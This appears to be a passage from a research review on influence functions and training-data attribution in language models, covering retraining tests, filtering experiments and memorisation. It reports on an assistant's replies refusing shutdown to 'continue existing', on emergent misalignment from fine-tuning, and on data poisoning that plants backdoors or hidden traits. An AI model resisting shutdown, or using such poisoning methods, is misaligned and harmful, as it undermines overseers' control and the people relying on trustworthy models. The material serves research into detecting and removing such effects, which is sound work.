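A further doubt is that K-FAC may have found sentences with reflexives only because they resembled the query. It found more of them when the models had trained on less text. But at 68 million tokens, filtering them out raised accuracy from 58.1 to 61.7 per cent, so there was no sign that the model had learned the rule from them. Even at 5.6 billion tokens, 96 per cent of the reflexive sentences it found contained the same reflexive as the query.

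The filters also made mistakes. In a hand-checked sample, only 62 per cent of the sentences selected by the filter for "which" questions contained the phenomenon, and the filter missed 38 per cent of the sentences that contained it. These errors make the score of 50.4 per cent hard to interpret.

BM25 scored 100 per cent on reflexives, matched the best influence method on "which" questions, and did worse on everything else. It scored perfectly on reflexives because the two sentences in each pair differ only in the reflexive. BM25 therefore ranks sentences containing that word highly, and the filter had labelled every such sentence as a source. For facts, the pairs differ only in the answer, so BM25 gives a high score to any sentence that mentions France, whether or not it mentions Paris. When the researchers ranked sentences using only the correct version, BM25 did much better on facts.

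The influence methods also depended on comparing the correct sentence with an incorrect version. Without that comparison, K-FAC's results were much worse for reflexives and negative polarity items. To trace behaviours like these, a user needs to know which alternative to compare them with.

Most of the other top-ranked sentences for the grammatical queries contained part of the phenomenon. For a negative polarity item, a sentence could contain a negation without the item, or the item without a negation. For the query "The boy hurt himself", it could be "The boy hurt his knee". For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two entities and 19 per cent mentioned both. Some 22 per cent were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to gradient rescaling, which gives a single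 mention more weight in a short text.

Sentences that name only one of a fact's two entities may still help a model learn that fact. The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the tested facts, and the filtered model still knew 398 of them, although it had seen no sentence that the filter recognised as naming both entities. But Sindlinger and colleagues did not retrain without the single-entity sentences that K-FAC ranked highest, so they could not tell whether those sentences had helped the model learn the facts or K-FAC had ranked them highly by mistake.

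### Retraining without the indirect evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of retraining test for grammar. They trained five small language models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and studied 15 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, they ranked the sentences by EK-FAC influence, set aside those that contained the phenomenon, and took the top 60,000 of the rest as indirect evidence. They then retrained each model without these 60,000 sentences, using the same starting weights and data order, and tested it on sentence pairs not used in the ranking.

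Removing the indirect evidence lowered accuracy more than removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five models. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. For reflexives whose subject contains a relative clause, removing the indirect evidence lowered average accuracy from 59 per cent to 34 per cent. Accuracy was 62 per cent after removing random sentences and 61 per cent after removing the 60,000 best BM25 matches. The indirect evidence was also fairly specific to each phenomenon, because removing it lowered accuracy on other phenomena by a median of only 0.3 points.

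These sentences resembled the queries more in structure than in vocabulary. They met the structural conditions for containing the phenomenon at a median of 4.7 times the rate of the random sentences, but their BM25 scores, which measure word overlap with the queries, were only 15 to 33 per cent higher.

Whether a source counts as indirect depends on the filter. The sentence "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" is indirect evidence here because it has no relative clause, but Sindlinger and colleagues would have counted it as direct. "Those products" counted as indirect evidence for agreement between "those" and its noun only because "products" was not on the filter's word list. A low share of direct sources can therefore result from a narrow definition of "direct".

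Dai and colleagues also found that removing 60,000 sentences containing the phenomenon did less harm than removing the indirect evidence, in the five cases with enough such sentences. The comparison is uneven because they chose these sentences at random but chose the indirect evidence by influence.

In some tests, accuracy fell below the 50 per cent or so that a model would score if it had simply forgotten the rule. It fell from 82 to 42 per cent for negative polarity items licensed by "only", and from 55 to 6 per cent for one type of reflexive. Removing the sentences that most favour the correct form leaves those that favour the incorrect one, so the models learned to prefer it. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the removal may partly have changed preferences specific to certain templates, because the ranking and the test used pairs from the same ones.

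Still, the experiment shows that a highly ranked sentence can matter without containing the phenomenon, at least as part of a large group. The shares that Sindlinger and colleagues report therefore probably underestimate how many top-ranked sentences affected grammar. None of these studies ran the same test for facts. Indirect evidence is also unlikely to explain the failures on harmful data, because fine-tuning on the harmless examples alone hardly ever made Llama 2 obey harmful requests.

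## Reading the training text ranked highest in large language models

Researchers who test an attribution method against a known source must decide in advance which training text should matter. In observational studies, they instead choose some answers from a large language model, rank real pretraining text by its influence on each answer, and read the highest-ranked text. This can reveal sources that nobody would have thought to test, but researchers have no known sources to check the ranking against.

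### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues carried out the first large study of this kind, on models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Many of their queries were replies from an AI assistant. They used EK-FAC to rank either the best keyword matches for a query or an unfiltered sample of the training data by influence. They estimated that, for most queries, they would need to search about 5 million unfiltered sequences to find ten as influential as the top ten keyword matches.

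The most consistent finding was that the top-ranked training text shared words with the query for small models and shared the query's theme for large ones.

| Query | Highly ranked text, 810 million parameters | Highly ranked text, 52 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant refuses to be shut down because it would prefer to "continue existing" | A news report about a government with no right to "continue existing" | A science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer asks why its crew must leave |
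| A word problem about selling clips | A legal dispute over the clips in a lift accident | A calculation of the average number of friends in a group |
| Binary search code with meaningless variable names | Text repeating the letters A, B and C | Binary search code in Java |
| A joke answer naming Justin Bieber as Canada's prime minister | A post about Nickelback, a band the answer mentions | A political satire about Brexit |

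Simple facts were an exception. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top-ranked text often contained the answer.

A test with translations supports the trend. Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English sequences for each of two queries, then translated the queries into Korean and Turkish. The English sequences had almost no influence on the translated queries in the smallest model, but their influence grew with model size, which shared wording can hardly explain.

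The examples in the table are weaker evidence, partly because the researchers selected them. Some sequences scored highly because of a few tokens and seemed unrelated to the query. Grosse and colleagues set these aside as spurious, although they could not tell whether the scores reflected errors or real influence. The passage about friends ranked second for its query, and the Java code ranked third.

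The trend may also partly reflect where the queries came from. The assistant that wrote the replies was larger than any of the four models, and the smallest model would have been unlikely to produce them. The smallest model's loss on such a reply may depend mainly on how well it predicts individual words, in which case training text containing those words would reduce the loss most.

Crowdworkers read the top sequences for seven of the queries and judged most of them relevant. But they saw only top-ranked sequences, so their judgements do not show how often people would find a connection between a query and a random passage. Comparing EK-FAC with the plain dot product of gradients is more informative. On the 810-million-parameter model, the top sequences from EK-FAC clearly shared words with the query, while those from the dot product had no noticeable relationship to it.

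Grosse and colleagues also compared influence across layers and found that, on average, it was spread evenly through the 52-billion-parameter model. For memorised quotations and simple facts, however, it was concentrated in the upper layers, and for mathematics, code and translation, in the middle layers. When the researchers counted only the middle layers, the top sequence for the inflation query discussed several economic indicators without mentioning the Consumer Price Index. Computing influence for the final layer alone would probably miss connections like this.

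### Sensitivity to word order

When Grosse and colleagues read the top-ranked text for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington", they found that it consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact, that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff, and measured how much different made-up training sentences influenced it.

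Rewording a sentence preserved its influence as long as the name came last. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less influence, and removing everything about the presidency from that sentence made almost no difference, so its remaining influence came from the name rather than its link to the office. The same happened with an invented substance.

Translation followed this pattern too. Most of the top 100 sequences for an English-to-Mandarin query gave the English first. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages reduced influence by at least a factor of ten, although in their printed example, influence fell only from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin text alone had an influence of 0.020.

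They suggest this happens because the network uses its lower layers to represent words it has already read and its upper layers to work out the next word. Training on a sentence that begins with "George Washington" changes how the lower layers represent the name, but does little to help the upper layers produce it.

This evidence is stronger than evidence from reading alone because the researchers changed one feature of the text and measured the effect on the score. But they did not train a model on the invented sentences, and a model might still learn to generalise across word orders over a full training run.

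### How widely influence is spread

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the most influential 1 per cent of sequences accounted for between 12 and 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Influence was therefore concentrated, but 1 per cent of even 5 million sequences is 50,000, and no single sequence dominated. On the paper's scale, a score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. For the 52-billion-parameter model, none of the eight queries examined had a sequence scoring above 1, and sequences rarely scored above 0.1, which corresponds to a rise in probability of about 11 per cent. Grosse and colleagues conclude that the model learned these completions from many examples.

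They also looked for copying and, apart from famous quotations, found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph. To check that their method could detect memorised text, they used six queries containing well-known passages, and the top-ranked sequences always included the exact passage.

The scores are a poor guide to memorisation. For Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families, the top-ranked sequence contained the full quotation but scored only 0.009. Gradient saturation probably explains the low score, since the model had already learned the line well. A low top score can therefore mean that a model has memorised something thoroughly, rather than that it drew on many sources.

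The search may also have missed sequences with much higher scores than any it found. The highest scores followed a power law, in which very large values are rare but not negligible. For three queries, including the one about shutdown, the tail was so heavy that the fitted distribution had an infinite standard deviation.

In three of Grosse and colleagues' queries, the assistant sounded like a dangerous or self-preserving AI. For the largest model, the top-ranked text was mostly science fiction about humanlike AI for the shutdown query, and articles about the risks of powerful AI for the other two. Grosse and colleagues take this to mean that the model was imitating descriptions of such systems, and call the result weak evidence that it wasn't planning. They acknowledge that if planning ability came from a great many examples, no single one would rank highly. Text about dangerous AI would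 probably also rank highly if the model were planning, because the queries are about the same subject.

### Procedures behind reasoning, answers behind facts

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, counted specific kinds of document, which left less to the reader's judgement. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents of 512 tokens each. They gave each model 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries. For the reasoning queries, both models calculated the slope between two points, the smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations.

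The top-ranked documents for a reasoning question should contain the solution if the model answers by retrieving it, or demonstrate a method if the model has learned one. Ruis and colleagues searched the top 500 documents for answers, using a larger language model and checking its hits by hand. For reasoning queries, they also counted answers to the separate steps if these together gave the full solution.

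| Found among the top-ranked documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the top 500, factual queries | 55% | 30% |
| Answer in the top 500, reasoning queries | 7.4% | 0% |
| Method for calculating a slope in the top 100, slope queries | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Documents that gave the slope method included a JavaScript function for the equation of a line and a multiple-choice geometry question. StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with a lot of code, appeared about ten times as often near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the training data. It was similarly common near the bottom, among the documents that made the answers less likely.

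A document that was influential for one slope problem tended to be influential for others with different numbers, whereas influence scores were uncorrelated for most pairs of factual queries. Similar formatting explains some of this correlation, but control queries that looked like the reasoning queries and required no reasoning mostly showed none. Per unit of information in the answer, a single document usually influenced reasoning answers less than factual ones.

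The lack of answers in the top-ranked documents is good evidence that the model did not rely on such answers for arithmetic, but it is not good evidence for the other tasks. Ruis and colleagues searched a random part of the 5 million documents and found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries. The model could have relied on the documents containing these answers, but they ranked outside the top 500. For slopes and linear equations, the same search found only three answers to steps, so most of the answers may have been absent from the sample.

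The form of the queries may also favour the conclusion, because the score measured influence on the whole reply. A short factual reply is mostly the fact itself, while a worked solution is mostly explanations and standard steps. Documents about the method would help a model predict that text even if it had memorised the final number. The control queries only partly address this objection, because their replies contained no method to predict.

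Ruis and colleagues consider another explanation, that reasoning depends on rare documents their sample missed. They think this unlikely because the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant, their scores correlated across problems, and the tasks were simple. But they describe their results as "evidence, and not proof", which is more cautious than the paper's title. When they retrained a model without highly ranked documents, its accuracy fell more than when they removed random ones. That test used fine-tuning data, so it supports the method but doesn't confirm that the pretraining documents in the main study had the effects attributed to them.

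### Averaging over 576 kinds of text

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue that scores for single documents are too noisy to interpret, because they depend on the approximations used and ignore how documents interact. They therefore averaged the scores over categories of text. They studied OLMo3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model with publicly available training data. They sorted web documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 combinations such as "Social Life, Q&A Forum". They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each combination, 5.68 million in total, and scored them with TrackStar.

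If the errors in the document scores were independent, averaging 10,000 scores would make the typical error 100 times smaller. But averaging does not remove an error that affects a whole category, such as a tendency to score conversational text too high.

The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tested social reasoning, which Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes as interpreting people's beliefs, emotions, intentions and everyday moral choices. ARC-Challenge tested science reasoning, and two parts of the MMLU benchmark tested knowledge of social science and of science and technology. SocialIQA drew on different categories from the rest. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), reports that SocialIQA's 576 average scores had correlations of 0.06 to 0.22 with those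 of the other three benchmarks, which had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another.

The highest-scoring category for SocialIQA was "Literature, Customer Support", at 16 standard deviations above the mean, though it scored below the mean for the other three benchmarks. Matlin and colleagues suggest that social reasoning is linked to complex literary and narrative content. But the documents in this category are short, conversational texts averaging 245 words, which do not fit that description well, and creative writing as a format scored close to neutral.

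A rare category of text can have the highest average score per document and still have had little total effect on training. The largest category in the corpus has more than 100,000 times as many documents as the smallest, but the study sampled the categories about equally.

To check whether the scores reflected real effects, the researchers used unlearning, which means training the finished model further so that it does worse on chosen documents. Within each of the 24 topics, they compared unlearning the highest-scoring documents with unlearning random ones. They repeated this three times per topic, giving 72 pairs for each benchmark.

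| Benchmark | Extra loss of accuracy compared with random documents, median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 percentage points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and technology | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA showed a clear effect, and for ARC-Challenge, unlearning random documents harmed performance slightly more. These weak results are more informative than they look, because unlearning, like training for one extra step on each retrieved document, favours gradient-based scores. Unlearning the documents that TrackStar selects should harm benchmark performance even if they played no special part in the original training.

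This comparison shows whether high-scoring documents matter more than others on the same topic. It does not show whether one topic matters more than another, such as literature more than software development, so it also does not directly test the map of 576 categories. The positive result for SocialIQA therefore supports the ranking of documents within topics, although Matlin and colleagues had turned to categories because they considered document scores unreliable. They have started to repeat the analysis on two other models.

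### Unsearched text and unmeasured effects

All three studies searched only part of the training data. Matlin and colleagues scored 5.68 million documents, about 0.45 per cent of the 1.26 billion unique documents in OLMo3-7B's corpus. A uniformly random sample of that size would have less than a 1 in 200 chance of including the most influential document. Such a sample is much better suited to comparing common kinds of text, because it will contain thousands of examples of each even if it misses the most influential one. It is therefore harder to show that a model relied on no particular document than to show which kinds of text tend to rank highly.

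None of the studies retrained a model without the pretraining text it ranked highest, so the scores are untested predictions. In controlled tests on much smaller models, Sindlinger and colleagues found that top-ranked text was relevant on average but often lacked the property the model was supposed to have learned from it. Even when a passage seems plausibly linked to a query, a reader cannot tell from the text alone whether it affected the model.

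The importance of a text may also depend on when the model encountered it. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) followed 18 versions of the Pythia language models through 154 saved checkpoints each and measured how far individual examples moved a model towards its final weights. Literature was more influential early in training, and text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics became more influential later. Although this measure differs from influence on a particular answer, the results suggest that rankings computed only from a model's final weights, like those in the other three studies, could miss text that mattered early on.

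## Changing the training data according to influence scores

An influence ranking predicts how changing the training data would change the model's behaviour. Researchers can test this by changing the highest-ranked examples, retraining the model and measuring its behaviour. This tests usefulness more directly than comparing the scores with the influence formula or the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which only shows that the calculation is accurate. Even accurate scores are no help if the formula stops holding during a full training run. Scores of the wrong size can still be useful, provided they pick out the examples that matter.

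A test that changes the training data according to influence scores should be compared with two others. One makes the same change to randomly chosen examples, to measure how much of the effect occurs regardless of which examples are chosen. The other chooses the examples with a simpler method, to check whether the influence calculation was worth the extra computation. The simpler method could be the plain dot product of gradients, or using a language model to classify each document by whether it would encourage the behaviour.

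### Early cases with simple models

Koh and Liang used influence scores to repair a dataset of emails. They flipped 10 per cent of the labels at random, so that some spam was labelled as normal mail and vice versa, and trained a logistic regression model on the result. They then simulated a person who checks emails in order of self-influence and corrects any wrong labels. This repaired the data after fewer checks than going through the emails at random or in order of training loss.

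Training loss is a strong baseline because the model tends to fit wrongly labelled emails badly. For logistic regression, self-influence is the square of the probability the model gives to the opposite label, multiplied by xᵀH⁻¹x. Ranking by loss uses only that probability, so the improvement must come from xᵀH⁻¹x, which is large for emails unlike the rest of the data.

In their hospital example, Koh and Liang tested whether influence scores could help diagnose a fault they had created themselves, and the scores pointed to four children in the training data. Their data-poisoning attack altered one training image per target and flipped 57 per cent of the targeted predictions. In all three cases, the part of the model they trained was equivalent to logistic regression, for which influence scores predict the effects of retraining well.

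### Attributing a trait instead of an answer

Recent experiments apply the same approach to language models that acquire unwanted traits during fine-tuning. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that a single answer makes a poor query for this purpose, because a trait such as sycophancy can appear in many forms and the loss on an answer depends on every word. They replace the loss with a measure of the trait itself. Each layer of a language model turns its input into a list of numbers called activations, a, and a direction v in these activations can represent a trait. The strength of the trait is v · a, and the score of a training example z for a query q is

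−∇(v · a(q))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The first gradient gives the rate at which the trait's strength on the query changes with each parameter. The rest of the formula is the same as in an ordinary influence score. Kowal and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, but the minus sign is needed for a positive score to mean that training on z strengthens the trait. In the four-number example, if the trait is θ, the 10 has a score of 6, which is positive because including the 10 raises θ.

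Kowal and colleagues grouped the training data by the features it activated in a language model. One of their queries was a fine-tuned model's violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer also mentioned identity checks and free speech laws. For this query, ordinary influence functions ranked groups such as legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences highest, while Concept Influence ranked slavery, conspiracy theories and criminality highest.

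The retraining experiments concerned emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Four datasets each combined harmless examples with an equal number of bad ones: extreme opinions, insecure code, dangerous medical advice, or wrong solutions to school maths problems. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on these datasets and used another language model to rate the answers for "evil" and sycophancy. They then used each fine-tuned model's worst answers as queries.

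On the Qwen model, removing the top-ranked examples substantially reduced the evil score for every dataset. Training on only the top 10 to 20 per cent could produce a higher evil score than training on everything. With insecure code, the score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high after training on the selected examples. Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions in these tests.

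The same study compared two cheaper scores, which need no gradients.

| Score | What it measures for a training example | Time for 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Effect on the query's loss, using EK-FAC | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Effect on the trait's strength, using EK-FAC | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Trait strength of the training answer, minus that of the model's own answer | 142 seconds |
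| Vector filter | Trait strength of the training answer | 57 seconds |

The times for the two gradient methods exclude fitting the curvature, so the vector filter's speed advantage is greater than the 20-fold difference in the table. Kowal and colleagues derive both of the faster scores from Concept Influence by replacing H with the identity matrix, ignoring how the parameters link the activations on different inputs, and replacing a gradient with a difference in activations. After these large simplifications, the scores no longer estimate the effect of removing an example.

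The scores that take little compute often matched or beat influence functions when the bad examples resembled the trait, as extreme opinions resemble "evil" answers, but were much less reliable when the examples did not resemble it. On the maths dataset, the vector filter sometimes failed completely, probably because a wrong calculation does not look malicious even if training on it makes a model malicious. The ranking of methods also varied. For sycophancy on the Qwen model, projection difference beat Concept Influence on the opinion and medical datasets.

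In a more realistic test, Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers. Training on all the data raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil score from 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5 per cent that the vector filter rated safest also gave an instruction score of 67, but an evil score of 0.8. The lower evil score may come partly from training on less data, because the evil score generally rose with the amount of data. The four methods they compared did not include plain gradient similarity or a language-model judge.

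### Removal compared with a language-model judge

Rosser and Lee (2026) made the comparison with a judge in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They then used each method to choose 6,000 documents to remove before retraining. The probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise the trait in a model's activations, and the activation method picks out documents on which fine-tuning changed the activations in the same direction as it did on the queries.

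| Method of choosing documents | Financial documents removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 0 | 18.7% |
| Random | 3,019 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC influence | 4,249 | 12.2% |
| Activation method | 4,058 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 0% |
| True labels | 6,000 | 0% |

EK-FAC barely improved on random removal, although it removed more financial documents than the activation method. The documents it missed may have been especially harmful, or some of the difference may be chance, since there is only one figure per method. Kowal and colleagues got stronger results with influence functions, but they used different data and models.

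The judge's task was easy because anyone reading a document could see that it gave reckless advice. Rosser and Lee's main experiment covered seven broader behaviours, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an argument, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They fine-tuned a partly trained version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 examples, removed the 10 or 25 per cent that each method ranked highest for a behaviour, and retrained.

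For most behaviours, no method did better than random removal. Only about 0.2 per cent of the documents combined "valid" with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", yet removing the top 10 per cent did not make the model say "your feelings are valid" less often. The exception was refusal, which the judge and the probe reduced most.

The rankings may have been right despite these failures. When Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, most of the behaviours still appeared, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. If almost any fine-tuning data brings out a behaviour, no one tenth of the data is responsible, and even a perfect attribution method would find nothing worth removing. Rosser and Lee suggest that the model had already learned many of these behaviours as part of an assistant persona, which fine-tuning brought out. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety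 properties fail*, an investigation of Google's Gemini models, considers a similar hypothesis, that pretraining fixes a trait so firmly that any fine-tuning data would produce an assistant with it.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting the same examples

Removal may also fail because it is a weak way to act on the right examples. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this by making different changes to the same examples. The behaviour was abstention, meaning that a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer or rests on a false premise. They used EK-FAC to rank 64,000 fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstaining answers, and selected the 1,600 with the highest scores and the 1,600 with the lowest. They then retrained four models after one of three changes:

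- deleting the selected examples
- doubling their weight in the training loss
- keeping the instructions but replacing the answers, either with a stock abstention or with a stock statement of willingness to comply

All runs used the same data order. Deleting low-scoring examples or doubling the weight of high-scoring ones should in theory increase abstention, but the effects were small and unstable throughout training. They were not reliably larger than the effects of changing random examples, and sometimes abstention decreased. Using other weights or selecting 800 or 3,200 examples instead did not fix this.

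Rewriting worked much better. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on the rewritten data.

| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten as abstentions | High-scoring examples rewritten | Low-scoring examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
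| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Rewriting high-scoring examples often caused a large early shift that faded as training went on, while rewriting low-scoring ones tended to have an effect that built up gradually. Gemma3-4B did not follow this pattern. Abstentions also became somewhat less precise. On OLMo2-7B, the share that were appropriate fell from 77 to 68 per cent after the low-scoring examples were replaced. But the gains were largest on the kinds of question used as queries, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

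The usual influence prediction concerns changing an example's weight, and Luo and colleagues stress that rewriting does not test it. However, the formula for replacing one training example with another helps explain why rewriting has a stronger effect than deletion. Suppose an example scores −1 and its rewritten version scores 9. Deleting the example removes the −1, for a gain of 1, while rewriting it also adds the 9, for a gain of 10. When the researchers rescored the rewritten examples on the original model, the scores of the originally low-scoring ones changed sign and increased the most, which fits this explanation.

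They also tested other ways of choosing examples for OLMo2-1B. Choosing by influence score had the largest lasting effects, ahead of TRAK, the dot product of gradients, gradient similarity after rescaling, training loss and a probe for unanswerable questions. When the new answers were abstentions, most of these alternatives did little better than random selection. These results are good evidence that the curvature correction helped. Ranking by the absolute size of the influence score also worked well, which suggests that the score was useful mainly for finding relevant instructions, regardless of what their original answers taught. A language-model judge might also find such instructions, but they did not test one.

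A second experiment tested the three changes on safety refusals in OLMo2-7B. The table shows results on harmful requests from the WildJailbreak benchmark. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.792.

| Change | High-scoring examples | Low-scoring examples | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |
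| Weight doubled | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Deleted | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |

Rewriting examples again had far more effect than deleting them or giving them extra weight. But rewriting random examples as compliance did almost as much damage as rewriting the high-scoring ones, so on this benchmark the new answers mattered more than which examples were rewritten. Rewriting high-scoring examples as refusals also hurt performance on XSTest, which checks whether a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. The score fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

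When Luo and colleagues used the ranking from OLMo2-1B to choose examples for the three larger models, it generally remained much better than random selection. A developer might therefore be able to calculate scores on a small model and use them for a larger one.

*Infusion* (2026) used influence functions for an attack that altered selected existing training examples to produce a particular behaviour. According to Luo and colleagues, the attack changed behaviour reliably only in image models, and its effects in language models faded with longer training. Replacing a whole answer changes what a model learns from an example far more than a small alteration does, which may be why Luo and colleagues' rewriting had lasting effects.

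### Traits that no single document shows

A judge should be less useful when the documents look harmless, as they can in distillation, where developers train a student model on a teacher model's answers. The student may inherit the teacher's unwanted traits even if developers first remove every answer that obviously displays them. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied this problem in *GhostBusters* (November 2026) using Phantom Transfer, a collection of answers from teachers with and without a planted trait.

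They introduce GradDiff, a method that identifies the planted trait without supervision. An influence score needs a query about a known behaviour, whereas GradDiff is used to find out what the behaviour is, so it is not an influence function in the usual sense.

According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), a satirical summary written by a language model, Rosser and colleagues also used MAGIC to decide which answers to change. Ilyas and Engstrom describe MAGIC as calculating the exact influence function.

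Barlark reports that the planted traits were attitudes to Reagan, Stalin, Catholicism and the United Kingdom. The student originally mentioned the subject 63 per cent of the time. Replacing 1 per cent of the answers with versions from a clean teacher reduced this to 37 per cent when MAGIC chose the answers, 31 per cent when a variant called SwapMagic did, 54 per cent when a judge did, and 61 per cent when they were chosen at random. If these second-hand figures are right, influence scores have a clear advantage over a judge when the signal is hidden. But the test was unusually favourable, since every planted answer had a clean counterpart, and the method required a lot of computation.

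In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) fine-tuned language models to continue lists of random numbers, without a teacher model. These lists contained no meaningful text for a judge to assess. The researchers used a first-order calculation to estimate how much training on each number would push the model towards naming a chosen favourite animal. They then retrained the model with selected numbers left out of the loss, which changed its stated favourite animal. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between random seeds and data orders for the same model.

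The effect of an example can also depend on the rest of the training set. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, found that some poisoned examples had little effect alone but created a backdoor when mixed with clean, contrasting ones. In one case, a model trained only on the poisoned data gave misaligned answers about 7 per cent of the time, the same as a model without this training. When four fifths of the data was clean, the rate rose to 16 per cent for prompts containing the trigger. A judge that reads documents one at a time would rate the poisoned examples the same in both training sets, but their influence scores could differ because the scores depend on a model trained on the whole set.

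## Membership, memorisation and deletion of training examples

If a training example measurably changes a model, someone who inspects the model may be able to tell that the example was in its training data. Membership inference means determining whether an example was in the training data, and the answer can be sensitive even when the example itself is no secret. *Membership Inference Attack Using Self Influence Functions* (Cohen and Giryes, 2022) describes a hypothetical model trained on blood tests from HIV patients. An insurer that has a client's blood test can't tell from the test alone whether the client has HIV, but could tell by discovering that the test was in the training data. An example is also harder to delete when the model depends on it more.

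### Memorisation measured by retraining

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define how much a training procedure memorises an example as a difference between two probabilities:

(chance of a correct label after training with the example) − (chance of a correct label after training without it)

The memorisation score is self-influence measured by retraining, using the rate of correct predictions instead of the loss. Suppose models label an odd photograph of a bee correctly 10 per cent of the time when trained without it and 100 per cent of the time when trained with it. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.9. A typical photograph of a bee scores close to 0, because models trained on the other photographs already label it correctly.

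Removing one example at a time would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70 per cent of the data. For every example, they compared the models trained with it to those trained without it, so each run provided information about all the examples. They used 4,000 runs for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and 2,000 for ImageNet.

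About 32 per cent of the ImageNet photographs had memorisation scores of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual and mislabelled ones. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random photographs, so memorised examples were more useful than average. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image strongly influenced a particular test image. Training without those training images cut accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 per cent and made little difference to the rest. Preventing memorisation therefore reduces accuracy, and they warn that most of the loss would fall on under-represented groups.

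### Why the influence formula gives a different answer

The Hessian-based score ∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z) is meant to estimate, without retraining, how much removing z from the training set would raise the model's loss on z. The score can be far too low for memorised examples, because a model that fits an example well has a small gradient on it.

The formula can give a memorised example a much lower score than one the model has never seen. In the earlier model, each example has its own parameter, which a penalty pulls towards zero. With the value 10 in the training data, its parameter settles at 8 and the loss on it is 2. Without it, the parameter stays at 0 and the loss is 50, so the true effect is 48. The formula predicts an effect of only 3.2, which is the squared gradient, 4, divided by the curvature, 1.25. For a 10 that was not in the training data, the gradient is −10 and the curvature is 0.25,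 so the formula gives 400, which is 125 times the score of the memorised example.

*SoK*, a survey of memorisation by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), recommends retraining for anyone with enough compute, because influence functions correlate poorly with leave-one-out results in deep networks.

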